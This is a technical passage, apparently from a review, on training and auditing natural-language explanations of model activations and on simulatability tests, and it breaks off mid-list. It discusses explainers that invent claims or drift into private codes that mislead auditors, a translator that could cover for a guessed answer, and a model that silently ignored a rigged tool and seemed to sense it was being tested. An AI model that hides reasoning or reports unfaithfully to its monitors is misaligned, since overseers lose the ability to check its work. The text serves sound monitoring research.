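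The translator lost almost no accuracy, but this was easy because its prompt contained the solver's final answer and the reward penalised any change to that answer. On test problems, the translator kept the answer 99.8% of the time.

The 35-point gap between the solver and the ordinary game probably overstates how much accuracy is usually lost by training for legibility. Kim and Lee point out that their helpful prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they didn't test them on people. This is much weaker evidence of legibility than the judgements in the 2024 experiment.

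### Whether a translation reports how the answer was reached

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's text. This is a much weaker requirement than the usual one, which also covers how the model reached that answer.

In one example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the faithful translator included both calculations. After eight rounds, it included only the first and then wrote "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator also calculated 126 but gave that as its answer, so the two solutions differed mainly in the last number.

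A reader can tell which one is right only by doing the missing addition. This is a single example, but we would expect it if the verifier could do the sum by itself. The verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the translator, which made them much closer in size than most of the pairs that worked in 2024. But a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters brought only limited improvement in a preliminary test, so size may not be the whole explanation.

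A translator can also add reasoning that the solver never used. It might write that today's and yesterday's loans together are four times 42, or 168. This shorter solution is valid and would satisfy someone who only wants to know whether 168 is correct, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know how the solver reached it. The problem becomes serious if the solver guessed the answer or found it in a leaked answer key, because the translator could still supply a valid proof.

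The translator's prompt included an instruction to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward depended only on the answer. An engineer who wants to preserve the reasoning should probably reward that directly. For arithmetic, she could check that every calculation in the translation appears in the solver's text, and that every calculation the solver relied on appears in the translation. These checks would catch the invented multiplication and the missing addition. Even then, the translation would be only as faithful to the model's computation as the solver's text, which may leave out part of that computation.

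Still, a separate translator has an advantage for auditing because the solver's reward depends only on its answers, which avoids the risks of grading its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues proposed the separation partly for this reason. A developer could show users the translation and keep the original for monitoring.

### Choosing the reader

The reader should be weak enough to need the explanation and strong enough to check it. An engineer can test both before training by measuring how well a candidate reader does without explanations and then with good ones written by people. If the reader gets 90% right without explanations, it has little reason to read them. If it gets 20% right both with and without them, it probably can't use them.

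*WST* (2025) includes a similar comparison in the reward by subtracting the reader's average result over ten attempts without the text. If the reader's success rate rises from 10% to 75%, the text earns 65 points, while a rise from 70% to 75% earns only five. Subtracting a fixed number doesn't change which text earns the most on a given problem, but it does show which problems are worth including in training.

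The reader also needs enough background knowledge. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to judge whether reasoning was correct. In maths, they raised fewer false alarms about reasoning that had helped them more in the earlier test. For graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They attribute this to facts the small models didn't know and couldn't work out from the text. A small model with relevant training may therefore be a better reader of specialised explanations than a general one.

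Among readers that need the text, stronger ones are probably safer. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack finished verifiers. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but two of the three kinds of attack still worked on the verifier with a thousandth of the compute until round 4.

A reader of equal ability can still be useful if the reward also covers the steps. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a teacher to explain known solutions to a student model of the same size. The teacher received a higher reward when its explanation made the student assign a higher probability to the solution. This alone would reward the teacher for just repeating the solution, so they added a penalty for words that the student, given only the question and the explanation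 so far, would find much less likely than the teacher did. A sudden jump to the answer lowers the reward because the student would find it unlikely. The penalty includes the worst single word as well as the average, so one such jump still counts in a long explanation.

The choice between a frozen and a retrained reader depends largely on how long training lasts. A frozen reader can't adapt to a private code, but it has fixed weaknesses that the explainer is likely to find during a long run. In one variant, Kirchner and colleagues kept the verifier frozen within each round and rewarded the prover only for a high score. In early rounds, the prover learned to get high scores while its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the reader on such failures can correct them, but retraining it only on the explainer's latest text risks creating a private code. For long runs, it seems best to retrain the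 reader in separate rounds, starting from its original weights each time and including misleading text from every earlier round. A frozen reader is simpler and may be good enough for a short run.

There is less evidence on whether to use several readers. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, two small models from different companies ranked the 12 reasoning models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of about 0.9. This suggests that one weak reader can represent others, but the reasoning models hadn't been trained to satisfy either small model. Such training can make readers disagree. In Wang and colleagues' study, the speaker learned to produce text that worked for only one listener.

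The reader's model family may matter too. When Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues trained their Qwen model with a smaller Qwen reader, it reached 77.0% or 77.6% accuracy, depending on the reader's size, but only 74.0% with a Llama reader. The Qwen models may share quirks that make their text easier for each other to continue, and a reward based on those quirks wouldn't necessarily help other models or people. If the budget allows, an engineer should train with readers from at least two families and hold out another family for testing. People should also judge samples throughout the run, since the experiments that used weak readers rarely also checked whether people could follow the text.

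## Checking that the plain meaning of the text carries the information

An explanation can make sense to a reader but help the receiver for unrelated reasons. For example, the receiver may depend on the exact wording, or on a few accurate phrases in an otherwise invented text. After training, an engineer can check for this by changing the explanations and comparing their claims with other evidence.

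### Rewriting the explanation

The simplest check is to have a separate language model rewrite each explanation without changing its meaning, then give the new version to the receiver and measure how far FVE falls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French, and shuffling their bullet points. All three changes lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training.

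The trend in the FVE drop over training matters more than its size at any one point. Every rewrite loses some detail and produces text that the receiver hasn't seen before, so FVE will fall a little even if there is no private code. The drop just after the warm start is a sensible baseline, because at that point the explainer has only learned to imitate ordinary summaries. The numbers below are invented.

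| Stage | FVE, original | FVE, paraphrase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the warm start | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| End of training, pass | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| End of training, failure | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

It also helps to include a change that should lower the score. When Dingeto tested Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when he masked the content words.

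Two other rewrites substantially lowered FVE in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests. One removed contradictory claims to make the text coherent, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. The researchers point out that both remove information, so the loss isn't clear evidence of a hidden code. But the drop after removing contradictions suggests that part of the reward comes from statements that can't all be true. The explanation with three invented surnames for one singer is probably an example, since a careful editor would delete at least two of them.

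An explanation can pass a rewriting test even when its plain meaning is wrong. For example, an explainer might write "market" whenever the passage is about a forest. A paraphrase might change this to "marketplace" and a French translation to "marché", but a receiver built from a language model treats all three words as similar, so it could still recover "forest". Rewriting can therefore detect a code that depends on particular wording or order, but it can miss a consistent swap of meanings. Testing with an independently trained receiver is a better way to detect such a swap.

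### Deleting or changing one claim

An engineer can find out which statements the receiver uses by splitting an explanation into claims, deleting one at a time, and measuring how much the reconstruction error rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for claims about the input passage. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the passage raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the effect of deleting a claim is only weak evidence of whether it is true.

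Šekrst and Geld argue that these results show sensitivity to how close the reconstruction is, not to whether the explanation is true. In their example, an explanation claims that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be all the receiver needs to find the right region of activation space. Replacing the second half with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words moved the reconstruction. They also note that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the passage, so the results don't extend to claims about what the model was doing.

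Deletion can also miss claims that matter. If an explanation mentions both "Korean court records" and "the Joseon dynasty", deleting either phrase may have no effect because the receiver can infer it from the other. Deleting related claims together, as well as one at a time, can help catch these cases.

Replacing a claim with a false alternative has the advantage of keeping the length and format the same. Dingeto did this with 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen autoencoder. The explanations scored an average of 0.84 out of 1, but only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, compared with 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. These percentages are lower bounds because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control with a topic that the activation was known to encode, reconstruction identified the topic only 28% of the time.

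Much of the missing detail was probably never in the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the general subject. The explainer seems to have filled in the rest.

The edits have to be small, since Dingeto found that changing more than the intended claim could inflate its apparent effect several times over. Once the engineer also knows whether each claim is true, the results fall into four groups:

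| | Score falls when the claim changes | Score barely changes |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | The plain meaning probably carries information | The receiver may not need the claim |
| False claim | The wording carries something other than its plain meaning | The claim is probably filler |

It isn't clear which part of an explanation usually matters most. The open autoencoders typically write three paragraphs, and the last describes the final token. In one informal test, removing the last paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two together had little effect. *NLA Thought Anchors*, which compared activations behind correct and incorrect answers, found that the first sentence mattered most. An engineer should therefore run the removal test on the kind of text she plans to audit.

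Training directly on this measure doesn't seem to help. Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the explainer for claims that affected the score. The reward rose both times, but the independent check of single claims showed no improvement. The explainer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

### Comparing claims with the input

Claims about the passage are the easiest to check, because the auditor has the passage. Lek and colleagues had a language model split each explanation into claims and label each claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. For the first two labels, the model had to quote the relevant words from the passage. The table shows the share of claims that were contradicted or unsupported.

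| Target model | Anthropic's released version | Standard recipe, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

In the released versions, these claims took up between 55% and 75% of the text. The rates probably overstate how much is false, because the judge received only the text before the activation. If an explainer correctly reported that the model was planning to end a poem with "rabbit", the judge could still label the claim unsupported.

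Accuracy depends heavily on the type of claim. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details such as quotations. Many false claims were related to the passage. For a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes.

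They also ran the explainer on each of the last ten tokens of a passage and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they had already appeared at earlier ones. However, neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same explainer describes all of them, so ten repetitions are much weaker evidence than ten independent observations. An explainer that tends to wrongly describe users as suspicious could repeat that error throughout a transcript.

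Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims in a final training phase of only 50 steps, which substantially raised the accuracy of checkable claims. The explainers became less likely to report concepts that they had injected into the target model, but other results didn't get meaningfully worse. This kind of training can correct only claims that the judge can check, so claims about the model's thinking may not improve as much.

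### Starting from deliberately bad summaries

In the summer of 2026, Zhang and Turner tested whether reconstruction training pushes explanations towards the truth at all, given how many false claims they contain. They did this by altering the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, but used 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their normal version reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below Anthropic's 0.75.

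In the first experiment, they added a sentence to the end of every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." They chose this line, from the Roman senator Cato the Elder, because Qwen is very unlikely to hold this view. After the warm start, the explainer reliably ended its explanations with the sentence. Fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning removed it completely.

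A fixed sentence is easy to drop, so they next asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries. One summary, for example, compared an unfinished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection for it.

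Zhang and Turner suggest that the 150-token limit on explanations accounts for both results, because words about Carthage took up space without helping the receiver. If so, the limit should also discourage other biases unrelated to the activation, but a bias that varies with the activation might survive. For example, if the summaries described every hesitant passage as deceptive, the word "deceptive" would help the receiver identify hesitant passages, so training might preserve it.

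In the third experiment, Claude had to identify the important features of each passage and then write related statements that were entirely false. For an advertisement about textile art from Latin America, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. Claude didn't fully succeed, because it almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly.

Zhang and Turner then had Claude Opus 4.8 score the claims in explanations of 1,000 new passages, giving generous partial credit. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the passage, because nobody knows whether it is also true of the model's computation.

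| Summaries used in the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in FVE but left most of the relative gap in plausibility. It made the false explanations slightly more plausible and the normal ones much less plausible. An engineer who looked only at the final FVE would have seen almost no sign that one of the explainers had learned from nonsense.

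One test passage described an exercise routine and broke off at "manual exer". Both explainers correctly described the text as related to exercise and ending with "exer", but they got the details wrong. The normal explainer described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people, and the other described a book.

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for the high FVE. First, a few true details may be enough, especially the final word, which Claude had kept even in its false summaries. A side experiment supports this. An autoencoder trained using only the last paragraph of each normal summary reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, compared with about 780 steps for a full run. Second, the false claims may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent different things about different passages, the receiver could learn to infer the passage from the invention, which would give the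 text a private meaning.

Deleting the last paragraph from the false explanations would help to distinguish between these two accounts. FVE should fall sharply if it comes mostly from a few true details at the end. If much of it remains, the invented details probably carry information themselves. Both accounts may be partly right.

Zhang and Turner acknowledge that the experiments used one small, fairly old model and a small dataset. Anthropic's explainer for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so larger models may behave differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training in their Claude autoencoders, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose with FVE in all three of the open models they retrained. The decline in plausibility is therefore unlikely to be specific to one run, but the evidence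 for it comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

### Looking for independent evidence

Claims about what the model is thinking need evidence from outside the passage. One source is a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a small number of recurring features. Researchers name these features by looking at the inputs that trigger them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between the features and the learned explanations. But the explanations were often more specific than the features, so a match usually supports only the explanation's general theme.

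Agreement with other evidence is more convincing when the explanation makes a specific prediction. In one test, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much different features contribute to an output. The graph showed that a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem and outweighed the feature for the tool's answer.

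Training data can also provide evidence. When explanations described the writer of an English message as Russian, the researchers suspected that some training examples were faulty, with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They later found such examples.

For some claims, the best available evidence is indirect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations could reveal that a model suspected it was being tested, even when it never wrote that it did. They couldn't observe the suspicion directly, so they changed conditions that should affect it. The explanations mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. They also mentioned it more often when the researchers pushed the activations towards awareness of testing, and generally less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

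These results show that the explanations track something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that that something could be the prompts' artificial style or benchmark format, since either would change in the same way. A more specific check would vary one factor at a time, for example by giving the model an artificial-looking prompt with strong evidence that the request is real.

### Editing the explanation to change behaviour

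A more direct approach is to change what the explanation claims and test whether the target model's behaviour follows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break suggested that it had already planned this. The test worked as follows:

1. Take the original explanation *z* and write an edited version *z′*, with "rabbit" changed to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
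2. Have the receiver turn both versions into activations and calculate the difference, Δ = *R(z′)* − *R(z)*.
3. Add this difference to the target model's activation at the line break, *h* + α|*h*| Δ/|Δ|, where α sets the strength of the change.
4. Let the model finish the poem.

When α was 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly half. Some other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

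The word "mouse" appeared in the edited text, so the edit may have just made the model more likely to write that word. This would show that the receiver can turn "mouse" into a useful direction, but not that the original explanation had correctly identified a plan. A second experiment reduced this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that it would earn a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the difference at a single position in the system prompt. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change to the activation. The edit did not add "odd" or any particular number to the explanation.

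This is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used. However, Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if it had read a new instruction. The result doesn't show whether the original state was a belief about rewards or, for example, a representation of the task instructions. The experiment was also fragile, because the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

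An engineer could strengthen the test by also trying the same edit taken from an explanation of an unrelated passage. If that edit changes the poem just as well, the success depends on the words in the edit and gives little support to the original explanation. The edit should also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

A failed edit is also hard to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, when they used an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. So an explanation may be correct even if an edit at one layer has no effect.

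### Training an agent to act on its own messages

Developers can also train a model so that its explanations influence its behaviour. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) did this in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* with an agent in a simulated building. Four ducks, each with a made-up name such as "dax" or "kleeg", stood in separate rooms. The agent had to find the duck with a given name and remember where the others were, because the names usually stayed the same from one trial to the next. It also learned from correct examples to report which room it thought each duck was in.

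The researchers distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A report is correlationally faithful if the agent behaves in line with it, and causally faithful if changing the report changes the behaviour to match. An ordinary reporting network can be correlationally faithful but not causally faithful, because nothing in the agent uses its output.

Feeding the report back into the agent as an input barely helped, since the agent's memory already contained the same information and it gained little from using the message. Roy and colleagues therefore reset the memory at random moments to its state at the start of the episode, while keeping the latest message. They tried three ways of training the agent to use this message. One rewarded the agent for finding ducks after the reset, another trained it to act as it would have without the reset, and a third trained it to restore its lost memory.

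To test the result, the researchers inserted a message that put the requested duck in a random room and recorded which room the agent visited next. When the message was a list of rooms, all three methods greatly increased the share of visits that matched it. When it was a sentence, such as one stating that the dax was in a room of a certain colour, the reward-based method worked best and the memory method was either ineffective or disruptive. Correct messages also helped the agents earn more reward.

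The messages had a stable meaning because the researchers knew the true locations and trained the messages against them. Someone who wants a language model to report its own beliefs usually has no such labels. The test also required a memory reset before each inserted message, so it shows that the agent could rely on its message when it had nothing else, but gives less information about whether the message mattered while the memory was intact.

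### What each check can rule out

| Check | What a clear pass makes unlikely | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | The receiver depends on exact wording or order | The claims may be false, or words may have consistently swapped meanings |
| Deleting or changing a claim | A claim that affects the score is only filler | The claim may be false but still help the receiver |
| Comparing with the passage | The explainer invented what it wrote about the input | The text may repeat the input and leave out the model's thinking |
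| Comparing with other methods | The claim has no basis in the model's activations | Both methods may have detected a related property |
| Editing | The wording has no connection with behaviour | The state may play a different role from the one described |

The comparison with the passage is a good first check because it takes little work and would have exposed the explainer trained on false summaries. Rewriting is also easy to automate, so an engineer can run both at every checkpoint. The other checks take more work and make most sense for the few claims on which an audit's conclusion depends. For those claims, a successful edit with good controls is the strongest evidence in the table, because only the edit tests whether the target model uses what the explanation describes.

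## Designing a test of whether another agent predicts better

Researchers usually run a simulation test to find out whether an explanation is usable, which the checks described so far do not show. The test compares a predictor's forecasts with and without the explanation.

Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing their predictions, though it takes less work. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had students rate explanations from 1 to 7 and predict the model's behaviour. They found no evidence that higher-rated explanations led to better predictions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, likewise found no correlation between how plausible people considered an explanation and how accurately it predicted the model's other answers.

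### The behaviour to predict

The predictor has to forecast the target model's output, even when that output is wrong. Suppose a model classifies film reviews and is right 90% of the time. Someone who ignores the explanations and judges each review herself could score close to 90% without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore made correct and incorrect model outputs equally common in their test, so that always giving the true label would score only 50%.

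Behaviour with a few possible outcomes, such as answering or refusing, is the easiest to score. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used short free-text answers and needed two scores, one for exact matches and one for overlapping words. The behaviour should also be fairly consistent, because no explanation can help predict random behaviour. An engineer can check consistency by running the target model several times on each input.

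### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the predictor forecasts the model's answer to a given input. If she also gets the explanation of that answer, label leakage can make the test trivial, as with the medical quiz explanation that only stated the model's choice. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining some examples and testing people on others:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's outputs.
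2. They predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

This design suits explanations that reveal a model's general habits. It also tests memory, because participants couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. Some said they struggled to remember what they had learned.

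In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, the model's answer and the explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed input. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, its second answer is correct, but its explanation has misled the reader about how the model decides.

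Predicting the model's answer to a new question is usually the better test for explanations of single decisions. The predictor already knows the original answer, so an explanation that only repeats it doesn't help. But an explanation can reveal the answer to the new question. Hong and Roth paired questions about the same encyclopedia passage, including some the passage didn't answer. One explanation said that the passage didn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question asked when that office was founded. The predictor correctly switched to "no answer", but it could have done so without learning anything about how the model reasons.

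### What makes a changed input fair

A changed input is fair if a good explanation of the original answer could help someone predict the new one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe three common mistakes:

- **Too small a change.** Varying one detail at a time doesn't test whether the explanation captures how several details combine.
- **An irrelevant or incoherent change.** Random word insertions and unconstrained edits by a language model can produce unrealistic cases, such as a patient whose record makes no medical sense.
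- **Too large a change.** The answer may then depend on facts that the explanation never covered. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, one would have to know what it believes about dollar bills.

Mayne and colleagues avoided editing inputs by using tables of real records, such as those of heart patients. They paired each record with another that differed in at most two features, and made sure the comparison records had a mix of correct labels. This makes the changed inputs realistic, but it requires tabular data.

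Chen and colleagues judged relevance case by case. They had language models write follow-up questions based on each explanation, and then asked people whether the explanation implied an answer. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, but "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks. For one set of factual questions, about 41% of the follow-ups had no implied answer and were left out. The remaining questions gave two scores:

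precision = share of questions for which the implied answer matches the model's answer,

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions.

The second score is necessary because each explanation shapes its own test. A narrow explanation may lead to several easy, nearly identical questions. Hase and Bansal dealt with this by requiring a prediction for every input, whether or not the explanation seemed to apply. It's probably best to choose the changed inputs before anyone has seen the explanation, require a prediction for each, and report separately the cases where the explanation implies an answer.

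Predictors also tend to repeat the answer they have just seen. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, call this anchoring and measure how often a prediction equals the original answer. Anchoring gave predictors no advantage in Hase and Bansal's test, because the model kept its original output for half of the changed inputs.

The type of change made to a question can also affect the results. When Hong and Roth rewrote yes-or-no questions in several ways, explanations usually helped a weak machine predictor most when the rewrite replaced a key term with a related one. For a stronger predictor, changing words such as "all" to "some" was among the rewrites where explanations helped most. They regard changes that produce larger gains as a more informative test. But an engineer who picks the changes with the largest gains and then reports those gains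 will overstate how much explanations help, so she should choose the changes in advance or on separate data.

### The predictor

Tests with human predictors are expensive and imprecise. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses to compare five explanation methods. The 95% confidence intervals for the methods' effects still extended about 8 to 13 percentage points in each direction, so a real improvement of five points would have been hard to detect.

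Language models can make many more predictions than people can, but they don't always predict as people would. Chen and colleagues measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task of the target model | Two people | A person and GPT-3.5 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

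GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. For the second task, this is a low standard.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) predicted the answers themselves in 600 cases and recorded whether each explanation helped, hurt or made no difference. Their results had a correlation of only 0.29 with those of a small language model doing the same task. People were better than the model at predicting people's answers, but worse at predicting other models' answers.

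A machine predictor can still be useful for comparing explainers if the ones that help it most are also the ones that help people most. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that trained agents did better with explanations that had helped people than with those that hadn't. An engineer should check whether this holds for her own task, for instance by giving people and the machine the best and worst explanations from a pilot.

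The gain also depends on how capable the predictor is. In Hong and Roth's experiments with rewritten questions, explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by 15 or 16. The stronger predictor had less room to improve because it was already more accurate without explanations. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also identifies the predictor. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five predictors from several model families, which makes their result less dependent on one model's quirks. Using several predictors also let them identify explanations that misled all five.

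The predictor shouldn't have trained with the explainer, because the two may share a private code, and the predictor could then score well even if people can't understand the explanations.

Training a separate predictor on the finished explanations doesn't solve this, because the predictor can learn the code from examples. Hase and colleagues trained their predictor on explanations paired with the target model's outputs. Its success shows that the explanations contain useful information, but it may not be relying on the ordinary meanings of the words. They also trained the explainer and the predictor together and penalised explanations that gave away the answer. For one model, the share of such explanations fell from 86% to 75%. They warn that this kind of training may widen the gap between how machines and people read explanations.

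For most tests, a sensible predictor is a general-purpose language model from a different family that has never trained on the explainer's text. It should also not see examples that pair this explainer's text with the model's behaviour if it will read more of that text during the test, because it could learn from them to read the text as a simple code.

### The baseline without explanations

In the baseline condition, the predictor should get everything except the explanation. For an explanation of an activation, this includes the passage the target model has read so far. Otherwise, an explainer that merely quoted the passage would appear useful.

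Chen and colleagues' precision score has no such baseline. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached about 80% precision on yes-or-no questions, but this doesn't show how much they helped, because readers might have guessed many of the answers without the explanations.

When people are the predictors, it's efficient to test the same participants on the same inputs before and after they see the explanations, as Hase and Bansal did. But participants may also improve because they have seen the inputs before. A control group that repeats the test without explanations would measure this effect.

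A second baseline replaces the explanation with one from another model. In Hong and Roth's test with encyclopedia passages, reasoning written by a Llama model raised exact-match accuracy by 24.0 percentage points when the task was to predict that model's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when the task was to predict other models' answers. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which any competent model could have provided. Mayne and colleagues used a stricter version, taking the substitute explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same original answer.

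It's also worth checking that the test can detect bad explanations. Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had rejected on questions it had answered correctly, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. If a test scores such explanations about the same as normal ones, an engineer can conclude very little from a small difference between two real explainers.

### Three scores and a worked example

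Let *A*₀ be the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them. The simplest score is

simulatability gain = *A*₁ − *A*₀.

When *A*₀ is high, there is little room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest possible one:

normalised gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

A score of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanations, 0 means the explanations didn't help overall, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. The score becomes unreliable when *A*₀ is close to 1. For example, an increase in accuracy from 0.96 to 0.98 gives a normalised gain of 0.5, but in a test with 200 cases that is only four more correct predictions.

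Even perfect explanations may not score 1 if the target model's answers vary at random. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit by scoring an ideal predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer. The limit was 0.78 for Qwen3-32B, compared with a measured score of 0.36, and 0.91 for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 0.35. Randomness therefore explains about a third of the shortfall from 1 for Qwen and a small part of it for Gemma.

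Neither score detects label leakage. Hase and colleagues proposed a third one for forward tests in which the predictor reads the explanation of the very answer it has to predict. The predictor makes three forecasts for each case, using the input alone, the explanation alone, and both together. If it is right from the explanation alone, the case counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted score is

LAS = ½ (gain in leaking cases + gain in non-leaking cases),

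where each gain is the accuracy with both the input and the explanation minus the accuracy with the input alone. Both groups count equally, whatever their size.

Suppose an engineer tests an explainer on 200 cases and gets these results:

| Cases | Number | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 120 | 80 | 104 | 0.20 |
| Non-leaking | 80 | 60 | 54 | −0.075 |
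| All | 200 | 140 | 158 | 0.09 |

Accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, so the gain is 0.09 and the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. The leakage-adjusted score is (0.20 − 0.075)/2, or 0.0625. All of the improvement comes from cases in which the explanation gave the answer away. In the other cases it made predictions worse, even though the first two scores suggest a useful explainer.

The engineer should also consider how precise these figures are. At least 30 predictions must have changed, 24 for the better and 6 for the worse. If only those 30 changed, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.04 to 0.14. The interval would be wider if more predictions had changed in both directions.

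The non-leaking group would probably have shown some drop even if the explanations were only noise that the predictor partly relied on. A case lands in this group when the predictor gets the answer wrong from the explanation alone, so the group will contain most of the explanations that point to a wrong answer. The six or more explanations that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one are worth reading.

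Adjusting for leakage made a large difference in one of Hase and colleagues' own tests, where a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. With one system's explanations, the predictor was right 93.7% of the time. But the leakage-adjusted score for those explanations was −15.8 percentage points, and the ones that didn't leak tended to mislead the predictor.

Leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. Explanations written by people leaked the answer an estimated 97% of the time on this task and 85% on a set of common-sense questions. But when leakage is this common, the few remaining cases make up half of the score, which can make the score very noisy. Reporting the gain and the number of cases for each group is more informative than reporting the combined score alone.

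### Predictors that solve the task themselves

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, adapted forward simulation to machine predictors. Their target models classified short texts, for example by the author's sentiment or the profession described in a biography. The explanations listed concepts that the researchers had extracted from a model's activations, each usually represented by the words that activated it most. One test has up to three phases:

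1. In the initial phase, the predictor receives a description of the task and sometimes a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it sees texts with the target model's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each output.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the outputs for new texts without any explanations, which would leak the answer.

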